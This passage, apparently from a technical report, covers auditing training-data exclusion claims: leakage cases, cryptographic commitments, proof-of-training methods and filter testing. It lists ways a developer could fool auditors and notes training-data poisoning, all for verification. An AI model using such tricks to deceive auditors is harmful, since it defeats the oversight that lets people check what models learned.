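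Web pages also change after their official date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. Some owners had updated their pages. Other pages had links to newer articles around an old one, so the date was correct for the old article but not for the whole page.

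In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) reported a more thorough audit of a historical corpus, about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He searched for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", copyright notices, and phrases with later dates. He read many matches himself because obvious signs of a later text were sometimes false. For example, Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914, and a report on a loan from 1908 mentioned 1968 because repayments would last until then. He removed 3,733 of the 298,102 documents, including 418 duplicates.

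Kocur also checked where the documents came from. Among almost 4,000 items from outside the Polish digital libraries, he found 13 scans from collections that lend modern, copyrighted editions. The catalogue's date field had not flagged any of them.

After this cleaning, the number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to 0. But the filter removed every document with that word, so the zero shows only that the filter ran. Similarly, if a developer deleted every document containing "husband", a zero count for that word would not show that the corpus had no text about husbands. Kocur acknowledges that later text could still pass the filter if it avoids modern words and dates.

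Kocur's corpus contained later text that it was meant to exclude. He had exempted one source, an online library of transcribed literature, from the filters he applied to the scanned documents, and relied instead on the library's labels, which give the literary period of each work. Such a label can correctly place a novel in the nineteenth century, but it doesn't show when the novel was translated. After training his models, Kocur read the library's records and found 90 documents that were certainly later text, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Including every doubtful translation and late work raises the total to 1,116.

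Kocur estimates that this leakage makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The library supplies about 0.7% of the corpus, so between 6% and 54% of the library's text may be too recent. An average over the whole corpus would not show how badly the exclusion failed in that source.

There was little sign of this leakage in the models' output. When Kocur prompted the largest model to continue a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year 1896 and described the collapse of a building. Anyone who tested only the model would probably have thought the corpus was clean. Kocur recommends describing the corpus as "bounded by source metadata, audited by content and provenance", listing the known leakage, and warning that there may be more. Similar wording for a claim about people would be easier to defend than "contains no human-related content".

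### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, consisted of nearly 6 billion links to images on the web, with captions, and developers used it to train image generators. LAION ran an automatic classifier to flag sexual images and tried to remove illegal ones, but the dataset still included links to some illegal images, which are so harmful that no amount is acceptable.

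In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's dataset still included more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel found the links mainly by comparing images with child-protection groups' databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a new version, having removed 2,236 links with the help of such groups. By then, developers had trained models on the original and released them.

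The suspected links made up about 1 in 2 million entries, far below the tolerance of 1 in 100,000 in the earlier examples. An auditor who opened 10,000 random entries would almost certainly have found none. Thiel could find them because a list of known images existed. The audit should come before training, because LAION could withdraw and replace its dataset but could not remove what other developers' models had learned from it.

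### Causes to look for

Most of these leaks came from ordinary steps in building a corpus, so an auditor can look for the same mistakes in a corpus that is supposed to contain nothing about people. Feedback from a general model is the hardest source to check. Even if the model never writes a sentence about people, it can still score text higher for having qualities people tend to like. Models may also pass on traits through text that does not mention those traits.

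| Cause | Where it happened | Equivalent for human-related content |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading metadata | The catalogue dated journals by the year the series began, which let later volumes into TypewriterLM's corpus | A catalogue lists a journal under mathematics, but some volumes contain obituaries of mathematicians |
| Later insertions by editors | Levine and colleagues name modern introductions and footnotes in old books as a source of leakage | A new edition of a geometry textbook opens with a life of its author |
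| Transcription software that adds facts | Levine and colleagues found that newer programs inserted modern facts into old texts | A program fills an illegible line in a laboratory notebook with a plausible remark about a colleague |
| Mixed documents | Some lines in C4 combined English with another language, and some old web pages had links to newer articles | A proof ends with thanks to Maria, or a page about magnets includes readers' comments |
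| Copies from other sites | RefinedWeb excluded wikipedia.org but kept Wikipedia articles from other websites | The developer blocks a site that hosts diaries but keeps pages that reprint them |
| A trusted source that skips the filter | Kocur exempted a literary library and later found recent translations in it | A physics archive skips the filter because its papers are technical, and its interviews with physicists stay in |
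| Later training with feedback from a general model | Claude scored talkie's answers and took part in conversations used to train it | A general model gives higher scores to friendly explanations, so the system learns what people find persuasive |

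## Getting access and fixing what is audited

Before reading any document, auditors must ensure that the corpus they are shown is complete and won't change during the audit, and that the developer has no influence over which documents they read. A developer who can still edit the corpus can delete the 12 diaries an auditor found and announce that the corpus is clean. A developer who chooses the sample can hand over 10,000 geometry proofs from a corpus that also contains a million diaries.

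### Fixing the corpus with a Merkle tree

The developer can fix which corpus is audited by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed a single document. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed by a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length. Adding one comma to the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

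A Merkle tree fixes the contents of the corpus and lets the auditor check a single document without having the rest. Hashing the corpus as one file would also fix it, but the auditor would then need the whole file to check anything. To build the tree, the developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With four documents, A and B give one hash, C and D give another, and those two give the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the developer hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the published one.

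Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a tree for 1 billion documents is about 30 levels deep (2^30 is about 1.07 billion). The proof for one document contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 960 bytes in total. The proofs for 10,000 documents take up 9.6 megabytes, and doubling the corpus would add only 32 bytes to each proof.

The developer can fix the records about each training example as well as its text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with a record of its source, licence and preprocessing. A developer making an exclusion claim could do the same and add the filter's score. If an auditor later found a memoir, the developer could not then claim that it came from a source outside the promised filtering.

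A proof also includes the hash of a neighbouring document outside the sample. Someone who suspected that this document was a particular web page could hash the page and check for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses a similar tree, states that with salts the other hashes in a proof reveal nothing about the contents.

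The developer needs a root for every stage of training, including the human ratings and the data behind any teacher model. It should publish each root before that stage begins, so the auditor can find leakage before the model learns from it. Reinforcement learning produces some of its data during training, so the developer can commit to that data only in batches as it appears.

### Drawing the sample

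Once the root is public, a random number that nobody could have predicted determines which documents are picked. The number could come from a lottery draw or from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues new random numbers at regular intervals. The auditor and the developer should agree in advance on the source and time of the draw. A program then hashes the number together with the root and a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) and converts each result into a position between 1 and 1 billion. Anyone can repeat these steps and get the same list of positions.

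The developer gives the auditor the documents at those positions, with their proofs. It can't substitute a cleaner document from elsewhere in the tree, because a document's position determines the order in which the auditor joins the hashes.

The auditor must draw the sample after the developer commits to the corpus. A developer who knew the sample in advance would have to clean only 10,000 documents out of 1 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses the same order to test a model. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to those texts.

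A developer could still fool a careless auditor in several ways. It could prepare 100 versions of the corpus, each with its own root, and choose the one that looks best after the sample is drawn. To prevent this, the developer should publish a single root in a place where it can't be replaced later. The developer could also dilute the leakage by padding the tree with millions of computer-generated files that the model never sees, though the auditor might notice this by comparing the tree's token count with the training logs. Or it could claim that a document with human-related content was on a disk that failed. The auditor should count every missing document as leakage, because otherwise the developer could lower the measured leakage rate by losing documents.

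### The pool and the removed documents

The access request should cover the pool and the documents that the filter removed, as well as the kept set, because the auditor can't measure the filter's recall from the kept set alone. Suppose the auditor knows that the kept set contains 10,000 human-related documents. The same kept set could have come from a pool with 2 billion such documents, in which case the filter's recall was 99.9995%, or from a pool with only 20,000, in which case the filter missed half of them.

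The difference matters because the leakage rate may be too low to measure with a sample small enough for people to read. In that case, the filter's performance on the pool is some of the best evidence available. The auditor also needs the removed documents to measure precision and to see what kinds of content the filter detects. If the removed documents include thousands of obituaries but no persuasive chemistry lessons, any such lessons in the pool are still in the kept set.

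With a separate root for each of the three sets, the auditor can check that the sets are consistent. The auditor draws random documents from the pool, runs the stated version of the filter on them, and looks for each one in the set where it should be. If the filter rejects a document that is in the kept set, someone probably bypassed the filter. If a document in the kept set is not in the pool, it came from a source the developer has not disclosed. Cleaning can change a document's text, so each document needs an identifier that stays the same throughout.

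A developer has little reason of its own to keep the documents a filter removes, so the auditor should ask it to do so before the filtering starts. Lack of storage is a weak reason to refuse. At about 1,000 tokens each and 4 bytes per token, the 3 billion documents removed in the earlier example would take up 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

### Whether the model learned only from this corpus

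A commitment does not show that the developer trained the model only on the committed corpus. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which also uses a Merkle tree to fix a dataset, notes that the tree establishes that the records are intact, but not that the training was done correctly. A developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and train the model on a different one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a subtler example, in which a developer trains a model first on privately collected data and then on the approved data. Every document in the auditor's sample would be clean, but the model would have learned from the private data too.

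*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed to close this gap with a "proof-of-training-data", a procedure a developer can use to convince an outsider that a model was trained on particular data. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). The hashes of the data determine a random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so the developer can't easily invent a second corpus that fits the same checkpoints.

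The outsider then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it has not seen, and the outsider can detect this with only 1% of the data. If part of the run looks suspicious, the outsider repeats that part and compares the resulting weights.

These tests are weakest against secret additions, which matter most for an exclusion claim. The memorisation test cannot find them because the outsider does not know which texts to try. Repeating the training can reveal them, and in one experiment it exposed extra computer code making up 5% of one of the run's 18 segments. But that code was about 0.28% of all the data, which is 280 times larger than a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 would allow. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection,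 and their method does not cover reinforcement learning.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that is better at detecting added data. After every update to the model, a program on the developer's computers adds a signed entry to a record, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. The program also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that their entries are true. The method detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time when the amounts were large enough to poison a model (deliberately make it misbehave).

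An exclusion claim may need a more sensitive test than that. If only the repeated updates can expose a false entry, a developer who falsifies k entries escapes detection with probability 0.99^k, which is less than 1% for 500 false entries but 99% for one. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, one update used about 490,000 tokens, or 1/18,000 of the data, which is more than five times the same tolerance. Repeating more updates would help but require more computation. The method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

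With attested hardware, the auditor trusts the chip makers instead. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's operator can't read or alter, then sign a report of what ran there, using a key that software can't reach. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip to sign fingerprints of the training data, the settings and the finished model.

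Their system can also certify that one dataset is the output of a stated program run on another. A developer could use it to show that version 2.3 of its filter produced the kept set from a particular pool. In their test, a preprocessing step took about 60% longer with certification when the data stayed on disk, and less than 1% longer when it fitted in protected memory.

Chantasantitam and colleagues do not consider physical attacks on the chips, which is a serious gap if the developer owns the data centre. They also leave proofs of training across many machines to future work, and developers train large models on thousands of chips. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protected mode severely slowed training on four chips, where every message between chips needs encrypting. Newer chips may do better.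 *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports almost no loss of speed after tuning, but it measured speed while models answered requests, not during training.

A zero-knowledge proof would not require trust in the developer or the chip maker. It shows a checker that a stated computation gave a stated result, without revealing the private data. However, these proofs are slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, even when the step changes only a small add-on to the model. Liang and colleagues avoid this delay by proving only how a finished model scores on the auditor's texts, so their proof does not show what the model trained on.

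In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a cheaper design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer publishes the Merkle root of its data before training, devices on the network record the traffic between machines, and the developer answers random challenges about individual steps. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. But nobody has built the system, and the researchers expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

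The table lists the largest models used in published tests. Lee and colleagues measured only speed and did not try to prove which data a model had trained on.

| Method | Source | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests and repeated training | Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters (124 million for the simulated cheating) | 1.3% of the training computation, plus the cost of repeating segments |
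| Signed record of every update | Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Attested hardware, one graphics chip | Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Up to 5.9% more time for full training and about 2% for fine-tuning, on top of the cost of the protected mode |
| Attested hardware, four graphics chips | Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, about 1.5 billion | 8.7 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long, or 3 times after tuning |
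| Zero-knowledge proof of one fine-tuning step | Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

For a large general-purpose model, the auditor still has to rely on the developer's records to connect the model to the corpus. The auditor can use those records to catch a crude lie. Suppose the logs show enough computation to train the model on 3 trillion tokens, but the committed corpus has 1 trillion and the developer says it used each document once. The developer would have to explain the other 2 trillion. The developer should save its checkpoints, random seeds and data order so that someone can repeat parts of the training later.

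### Forms of access

Anyone can run every check on the data in an open corpus, such as Common Pile or Dolma, a large web corpus. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) released 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, the filtered set they used to train two models, and all the code for collecting and processing the text. An auditor can compare the full and filtered sets to find what the filtering removed. The main risk is that an open corpus may become unavailable. Copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier corpus. After a takedown, an auditor can't repeat earlier checks without a saved copy.

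In a supervised room, the auditor reads documents on a computer with no outside connection and takes away only what the developer has agreed to release. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement for records of AI computing, with random samples drawn from records the operator has already committed to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could also repeat parts of the training. An auditor in such a room can label a sample, and can also test the filter if the pool is available there. But outsiders can't check the labels against the documents, and the auditor can't return a year later with a better classifier unless the contract allows it.

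Some developers may agree only to run the auditor's searches themselves and report the results. The auditor might learn that "my late husband" occurs 40 times, but not whether the phrase comes from 40 diaries or 40 copies of a grammar exercise. Without documents to label, the auditor cannot independently estimate the leakage rate or measure the filter's recall. Sending the developer a classifier to run would not solve this, because the auditor could not check its mistakes on this corpus.

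The developer could also report a false number. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system meant to prevent this. The developer commits to its data and model, proves that the model came from that data, and later runs computations that auditors request and proves the results. The auditor could then trust the count of 40 but still could not read the 40 documents.

If the developer provides only a summary, such as one required by law, the auditor can't draw a sample, search the corpus or test the filter. The auditor can only look for contradictions in the documentation and test the finished model.

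### Secrecy, independence and pay

Developers have several reasons to refuse fuller access. Copyright may pose the largest financial risk. Kandpal and colleagues point to numerous lawsuits against developers of language models, with possible damages in the billions of dollars, and a published corpus would show plaintiffs which works the developer had copied. Excluding human-related content does not avoid this problem, since physics textbooks are under copyright too. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, especially from audit methods like Choi and colleagues', which require them to hand over their code and the model's weights.

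Personal data is a good reason to keep the pool and the removed documents private, because the filter gathers the diaries and medical histories in one place. But if the exclusion claim is true, the kept set should contain hardly any personal data, so a developer who withholds it on this ground casts doubt on its own claim. The developer could meet most of these objections by showing auditors the pool and the removed documents in a supervised room, and could publish as much of the kept set as copyright allows.

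The developer will often pay the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient about borderline documents. To reduce this pressure, the developer can agree to the fee before the sample is drawn, pay it whatever the result, and give the auditor the right to publish a failure. The auditor should own no shares in the developer and sell it no other services. Having a regulator or an industry fund choose and pay the auditor would be better still.

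The commitment also makes an auditor's leniency easier to detect. Years later, a second auditor can use the same root and random number to draw the same sample, then compare their labels with the first auditor's. This works only if the developer still has the documents, so the contract should set a retention period.

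## Testing the filter

Once the developer has fixed the pool, the removed documents and the kept set, the auditor can test the filter by running it on documents whose correct labels are known and counting its mistakes. The auditor will usually have to get the filter from the developer. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to release their filtering code. A few developers have published tests of their filters with high scores, but the scores depend heavily on which documents the developers chose for the test.

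### Why recall decides the claim

A test sorts documents into four groups by whether each is human-related and whether the filter removed it. The four counts form a confusion table. The table below describes a filter that barely meets the tolerance in the earlier example. The pool has 4 billion documents, half of them human-related, and the filter keeps 1 billion.

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
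|---|---|---|
| Human-related | 1,999,990,000 (true positives) | 10,000 (false negatives) |
| Clean | 1,000,010,000 (false positives) | 999,990,000 (true negatives) |

The top row gives the recall of 99.9995% worked out earlier, and the left column gives the precision of about 67%. A false positive wastes a clean document but can't put human-related content into the kept set, so the leakage consists only of false negatives. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) simulates filters of different quality on a small corpus of English and Spanish stories. It uses the same relationship, in which the unflagged text contains a share of the target content equal to 1 minus the recall.

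Developers often report a single score that combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it is a poor measure for checking an exclusion claim. The filter in the table has an F1 of only 0.80. A filter with 94% precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.94 but miss 120 million human-related documents, which would make up 6% of the documents it kept.

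Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the filter removes the document. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford, whose document classifier for medical text had an F1 of 0.941, found that even bad classifiers could become good filters if they set the threshold for very high recall and scaled up the model. However, they judged a filter by what the trained model had learned rather than by how many documents got through.

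A test result applies only to the threshold used in the test. If a developer measures recall at a threshold of 0.01 but then filters the corpus at 0.2 because the lower setting deleted too much physics, the published recall does not apply to the filter used on the corpus.

### Test documents unlike the corpus

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The best detector the researchers compared was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model given written instructions on what to flag. It had an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, with an F1 of 0.94.

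A filter with an F1 of 0.94 can have any recall from about 89% to 100%, depending on its precision. With 2 billion human-related documents in the pool, it could miss anywhere from none to about 226 million of them.

The test documents are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse such requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. For the harmless ones, the model answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A filter that can tell these two sets of exam answers apart may do much worse on forum posts, patents and badly scanned manuals.

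Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the detector with the best test score, as a second step after the small model. This made the filter worse in practice, since the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest the reason is that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test.

They also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision, but to check its recall they would have had to read documents it had passed.

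The chosen filter modestly reduced accuracy on WMDP, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because the model lost a third of its margin over guessing. The remaining two thirds could come from documents that the filter missed, or from ordinary science that it was meant to keep.

### A word list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they wanted to avoid running a model on every document. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers to make a list of 6,178, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". A document counted as suspicious if it contained at least two of these terms. This step cleared 91.58% of the main training documents and 90.64% of those for a later stage without a classifier.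 In the full design, a small classifier then checks the suspicious documents and releases the harmless ones. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The keyword list reduces the classifier's work much only if the subject is rare. A list broad enough to catch most writing about people would flag at least half of the pool in the earlier example, leaving the classifier billions of documents to process. Requiring two listed terms would also be risky, because a proof that ends "thanks to Maria" might contain only one and so never reach the classifier.

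O'Brien and colleagues report that the word list had a recall of 98.0% on a test set made from scientific papers, some of them rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. When they added web pages that a language model had labelled, recall was 98.2%. The list had already flagged all of the added pages, so it could not miss any of them, and the second figure is not evidence that the list works on the open web.

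The published numbers fit this explanation. The first test set contained 9,782 documents that the list should have caught, and a recall of 98.0% means it missed about 194. Adding 1,027 documents that the list was certain to catch gives 194 misses out of 10,809, or a recall of 98.2%. To measure the list's recall on web pages, someone would have to label a sample of the pages it let through.

A recall of 98% would leave 40 million human-related documents in the earlier example. That recall was good enough for O'Brien and colleagues because they wanted a model that knew little about the subject they were filtering out. They did not claim that the corpus contained none of it. When they removed everything the list flagged, the model's average score on two versions of WMDP's biology questions fell from 39.7% to 29.9%.

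They used the classifier in only one of their two main filters, and only for the later stage of training. There it roughly halved the share of documents removed, from 9.36% to 4.96%, but they note that this second step produces more false negatives. A chained filter like this removes a document only if both steps flag it, so its recall is the product of the two steps' recalls. If each step catches 95% of the human-related documents it sees, the chain catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

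A developer claiming that a corpus contains no human-related content should remove a document if either of two detectors flags it. If each detector had a recall of 95% and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.05 of the human-related documents, for a combined recall of 99.75%. Real detectors tend to miss the same documents, so the gain is usually smaller. Chen and colleagues tried adding a list of named weapons-related terms to their classifier in this way and got no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of what was on the list.

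The Deep Ignorance classifier can't process a very long document at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split each document into pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored above 0.0105. This method is worth copying in a filter for human-related content, because it would have a fair chance of catching an author's biography on the last page of a textbook.

### A word list tuned on its own test

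Tice and colleagues manually compiled a list of terms for removing discussion of AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", are enough on their own to remove a document. Others, such as "robot", count only if the document also contains a listed negative term such as "kills". The finished list flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for the next stage.

They checked the list on 529 documents that they had labelled themselves, 230 of which described AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. A perfect score on those documents therefore reflects how they built the list, since adding words until a list catches 230 particular documents guarantees that it catches them, however badly it does on others.

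The choice of documents also favoured a word list. Most of the 529 came from web pages that contained science-fiction terms, from a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and from a collection of AI safety writing. A story about a hostile machine, written without the usual vocabulary, was unlikely to be among them. Tice and colleagues say their filter captures most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of AI, but this test is weak evidence for that. They also say the approach is probably unsuitable for training production models.

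Suppose, however, that an auditor collected 230 fresh examples at random and the list caught every one. If the true recall is r, the probability of catching all n examples is r^n. The lowest recall that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

With 230 examples, the test would support a recall of at least 98.7%. The filter could still miss up to 26 million of 2 billion human-related documents.

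To support a recall of 99.9995%, the filter would have to catch about 600,000 fresh examples without a miss. Labelling them at one minute per document would take one person about five years of full-time work. With a single miss, the test would need about 950,000 examples. A test set small enough to label in practice can therefore reveal that a filter is too weak to support a strict claim of no human-related content, but it can't confirm that the filter is good enough.

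### Building an independent test set

A smaller test set is still worth building, because it can show which kinds of document get through the developer's filter. The auditor should choose the documents without using that filter. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to suppress medical knowledge during training, used one classifier both to select training data and to define some of its test data, and acknowledges that the two may share blind spots. If a classifier can't recognise a medical document written as a poem, it will put the poem in the non-medical part of the test set, and the filter will seem to have handled it correctly.

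The auditor can start with random documents from the pool, which show how the filter does on common material. Rare types of document need a separate search, since a random sample of a few thousand may contain hardly any. The most useful types are those that differ from the examples the developer probably used to build the filter:

- Other languages, including ones with little text online. People who speak the language should label these documents, and some should be original writing, because translations of English test documents are likely to be easier.
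- Computer code. A program may contain no prose but come with a test file of 500 invented customers and their complaints.
- Tables, such as a school's exam marks or the finishing times in a marathon, which have no sentences for a classifier to read.
- Scanned text, in which "husband" may have become "hufband" or "hu5band" and so got past a word list.
- Fiction, especially when the characters are not human. A fable about a jealous fox is about human jealousy.
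- Oblique mentions. "The kettle was cold and four days of post lay on the mat" tells a reader a good deal about somebody without mentioning a person.

The set also needs long technical documents with a single sentence about people, placed at the beginning, middle or end. To measure precision, it needs clean documents that look suspicious. Newton, Doppler and Boltzmann appear throughout physics, so a filter that removes every surname will remove much of physics.

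The auditor should report recall for each type of document separately, because a rare type can account for nearly all of the leakage. Suppose the pool contains 2 billion human-related documents, 90% of which are English prose. A filter that catches 99.99% of the English prose but only 90% of the rest would miss 180,000 English documents and 20 million others. A developer who tested it only on English prose would underestimate the leakage by a factor of about 100.

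Two people should label each document in the test set using the written guide, and the auditor should keep the set secret until the developer has finalized the filter's version and threshold. The set can be used for only one test. If the developer sees which documents got through and uses that to improve the filter, a second test on the same documents would repeat Tice and colleagues' problem.

### Seeding the pipeline

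A test set measures the filter in isolation, but many leaks happen because someone never ran the filter on a particular source. Seeding can catch these leaks. The auditor adds marked documents at the start of the pipeline, before text extraction, and later counts how many reach the kept set. The seeds should go into every source, including those the developer trusts. A few seeded novels in the literary library that Kocur exempted from his filters would have shown that the library was unfiltered.

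Each seed needs a mark that the auditor can still find after cleaning. An invented but ordinary-looking phrase, such as the name of a village that does not exist, works better than a code number, which a cleaning program might delete. The phrase should appear several times, in case the extraction software cuts part of the page. The auditor must check that the mark itself does not trigger the filter. The engineers who run the filter should not know which documents are seeds.

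Filtering steps that don't target human-related content can also remove a seed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline keeps only 2.1% of the text in its pool after removing duplicates, non-English text and low-quality pages. If 10,000 seeds fared like average text in such a pipeline, about 9,800 would be removed even if the developer never ran the filter for human-related content.

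The auditor should therefore count the seeds just before and just after that filter. If 210 reach it and 3 get through, the estimated recall is 207 out of 210, or 98.6%. If the auditor counted only the survivors among the original 10,000, the estimate would be 99.97%.

Seeds take less work than labelled documents from the pool, because the auditor already knows what they are. But even if the filter caught all of the 10,000 seeds that reached it, up to 600,000 human-related documents in the earlier example could still have got past it. The auditor could have a language model write the 600,000 seeds that the strict tolerance requires, but they might all resemble one another, as the synthetic test documents in Chen and colleagues' study probably did. Seeds collected from new web pages, old books and private archives would be more convincing.

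The developer has to remove the surviving seeds before training, or the audit will add human-related content to the corpus. If filtering has finished when the auditor arrives, the developer can add seeds to a copy of part of the pool and rerun the whole pipeline on it. This would test the software but not the original run, in which someone may have skipped a source or used a different threshold.

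### Estimating what two detectors both missed

An auditor can use capture-recapture to estimate how many human-related documents are in the kept set, including those that no detector has found. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the auditor runs two new detectors on the kept set, and people read everything that either one flags and discard the false alarms. The first detector has found 6,000 human-related documents and the second 5,000, and 3,000 are on both lists. The second detector therefore caught half of the first one's finds. If it catches half of all the human-related documents, its 5,000 finds imply a total of 10,000. In general,

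estimated total = (first detector's finds × second detector's finds) / shared finds

The two lists contain 8,000 different documents (6,000 + 5,000 − 3,000), so both detectors missed an estimated 2,000. In a kept set of 1 billion documents, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 allows 10,000. The 8,000 confirmed finds are within that limit, but the estimated total of 10,000 is exactly at it.

The calculation assumes that a document found by one detector is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two similar detectors break this assumption, because they find the same easy documents and miss the same hard ones. If they had 4,000 documents in common instead of 3,000, the estimate would fall to 7,500, even though the corpus had not changed.

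Both detectors may be unable to detect some documents. For example, the kept set might contain 20,000 human-related documents, half in English and half in languages that neither detector can read. If the detectors independently find 60% and 50% of the English documents, they will produce the same numbers as above. The estimate will be 10,000, half the true total, and the error will not be detectable from the counts.

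Stranisci and Hardmeier's results show how much the choice of detectors can matter. They ran three classifiers for harmful language on the same web text. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check 2,155 and a FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity Check also flagged about 90% of Perspective API's sentences, but only 35.8% of FastText's. If every flag were correct, the first overlap would imply a total of about 2,400 harmful sentences and the second about 6,000. Profanity Check and FastText together flagged nearly 3,900 different sentences, so the estimate of 2,400 would be too low.

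Nobody read the flagged text to confirm the flags, and the three classifiers' criteria for harm differ somewhat, so neither total is a real measurement. An auditor who uses the method should choose detectors that work in different ways, such as a word list and a classifier that compares meanings, and treat the result as a minimum. If that minimum exceeds the tolerance, the claim is probably false.

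### What over-removal costs

A developer can raise recall by lowering the threshold, or by adding detectors and removing every document that any of them flags, but both changes also delete clean documents. The filter in the confusion table deletes half of the clean documents.

Some evidence suggests that developers can tolerate such losses. They already discard most of what they collect, as with DCLM-Baseline, which kept 2.1%. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a precision of only 44% to 58% on their test sets, yet removing everything it flagged lowered the model's average score on four general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%. EleutherAI's summary of the project, *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

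That list removed less than a tenth of the documents, mostly from one part of biology, so the result may not apply to a filter that removes three quarters of the pool. Removing more text also doesn't always remove more of the target. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia. It removed about 15% of the sentences they examined but kept about nine in ten of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer shouldn't count ordinary quality filtering towards an exclusion claim unless someone has measured its effect on human-related content.

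Filters also remove mentions of some groups at higher rates than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for named people in five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each, and used a public database to identify their gender and origin. They then applied five filters for harmful language and two for quality. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. One list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. This is partly because the harm filters target sexual content, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. Both quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

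If a filter meant to exclude people altogether misses mentions of some groups more often than others, the text that gets through will describe some groups more than others, and whatever the model learns about people will be lopsided. The clean documents that the filter wrongly removes will also be concentrated in certain subjects. It will probably delete far more epidemiology and ergonomics than number theory.

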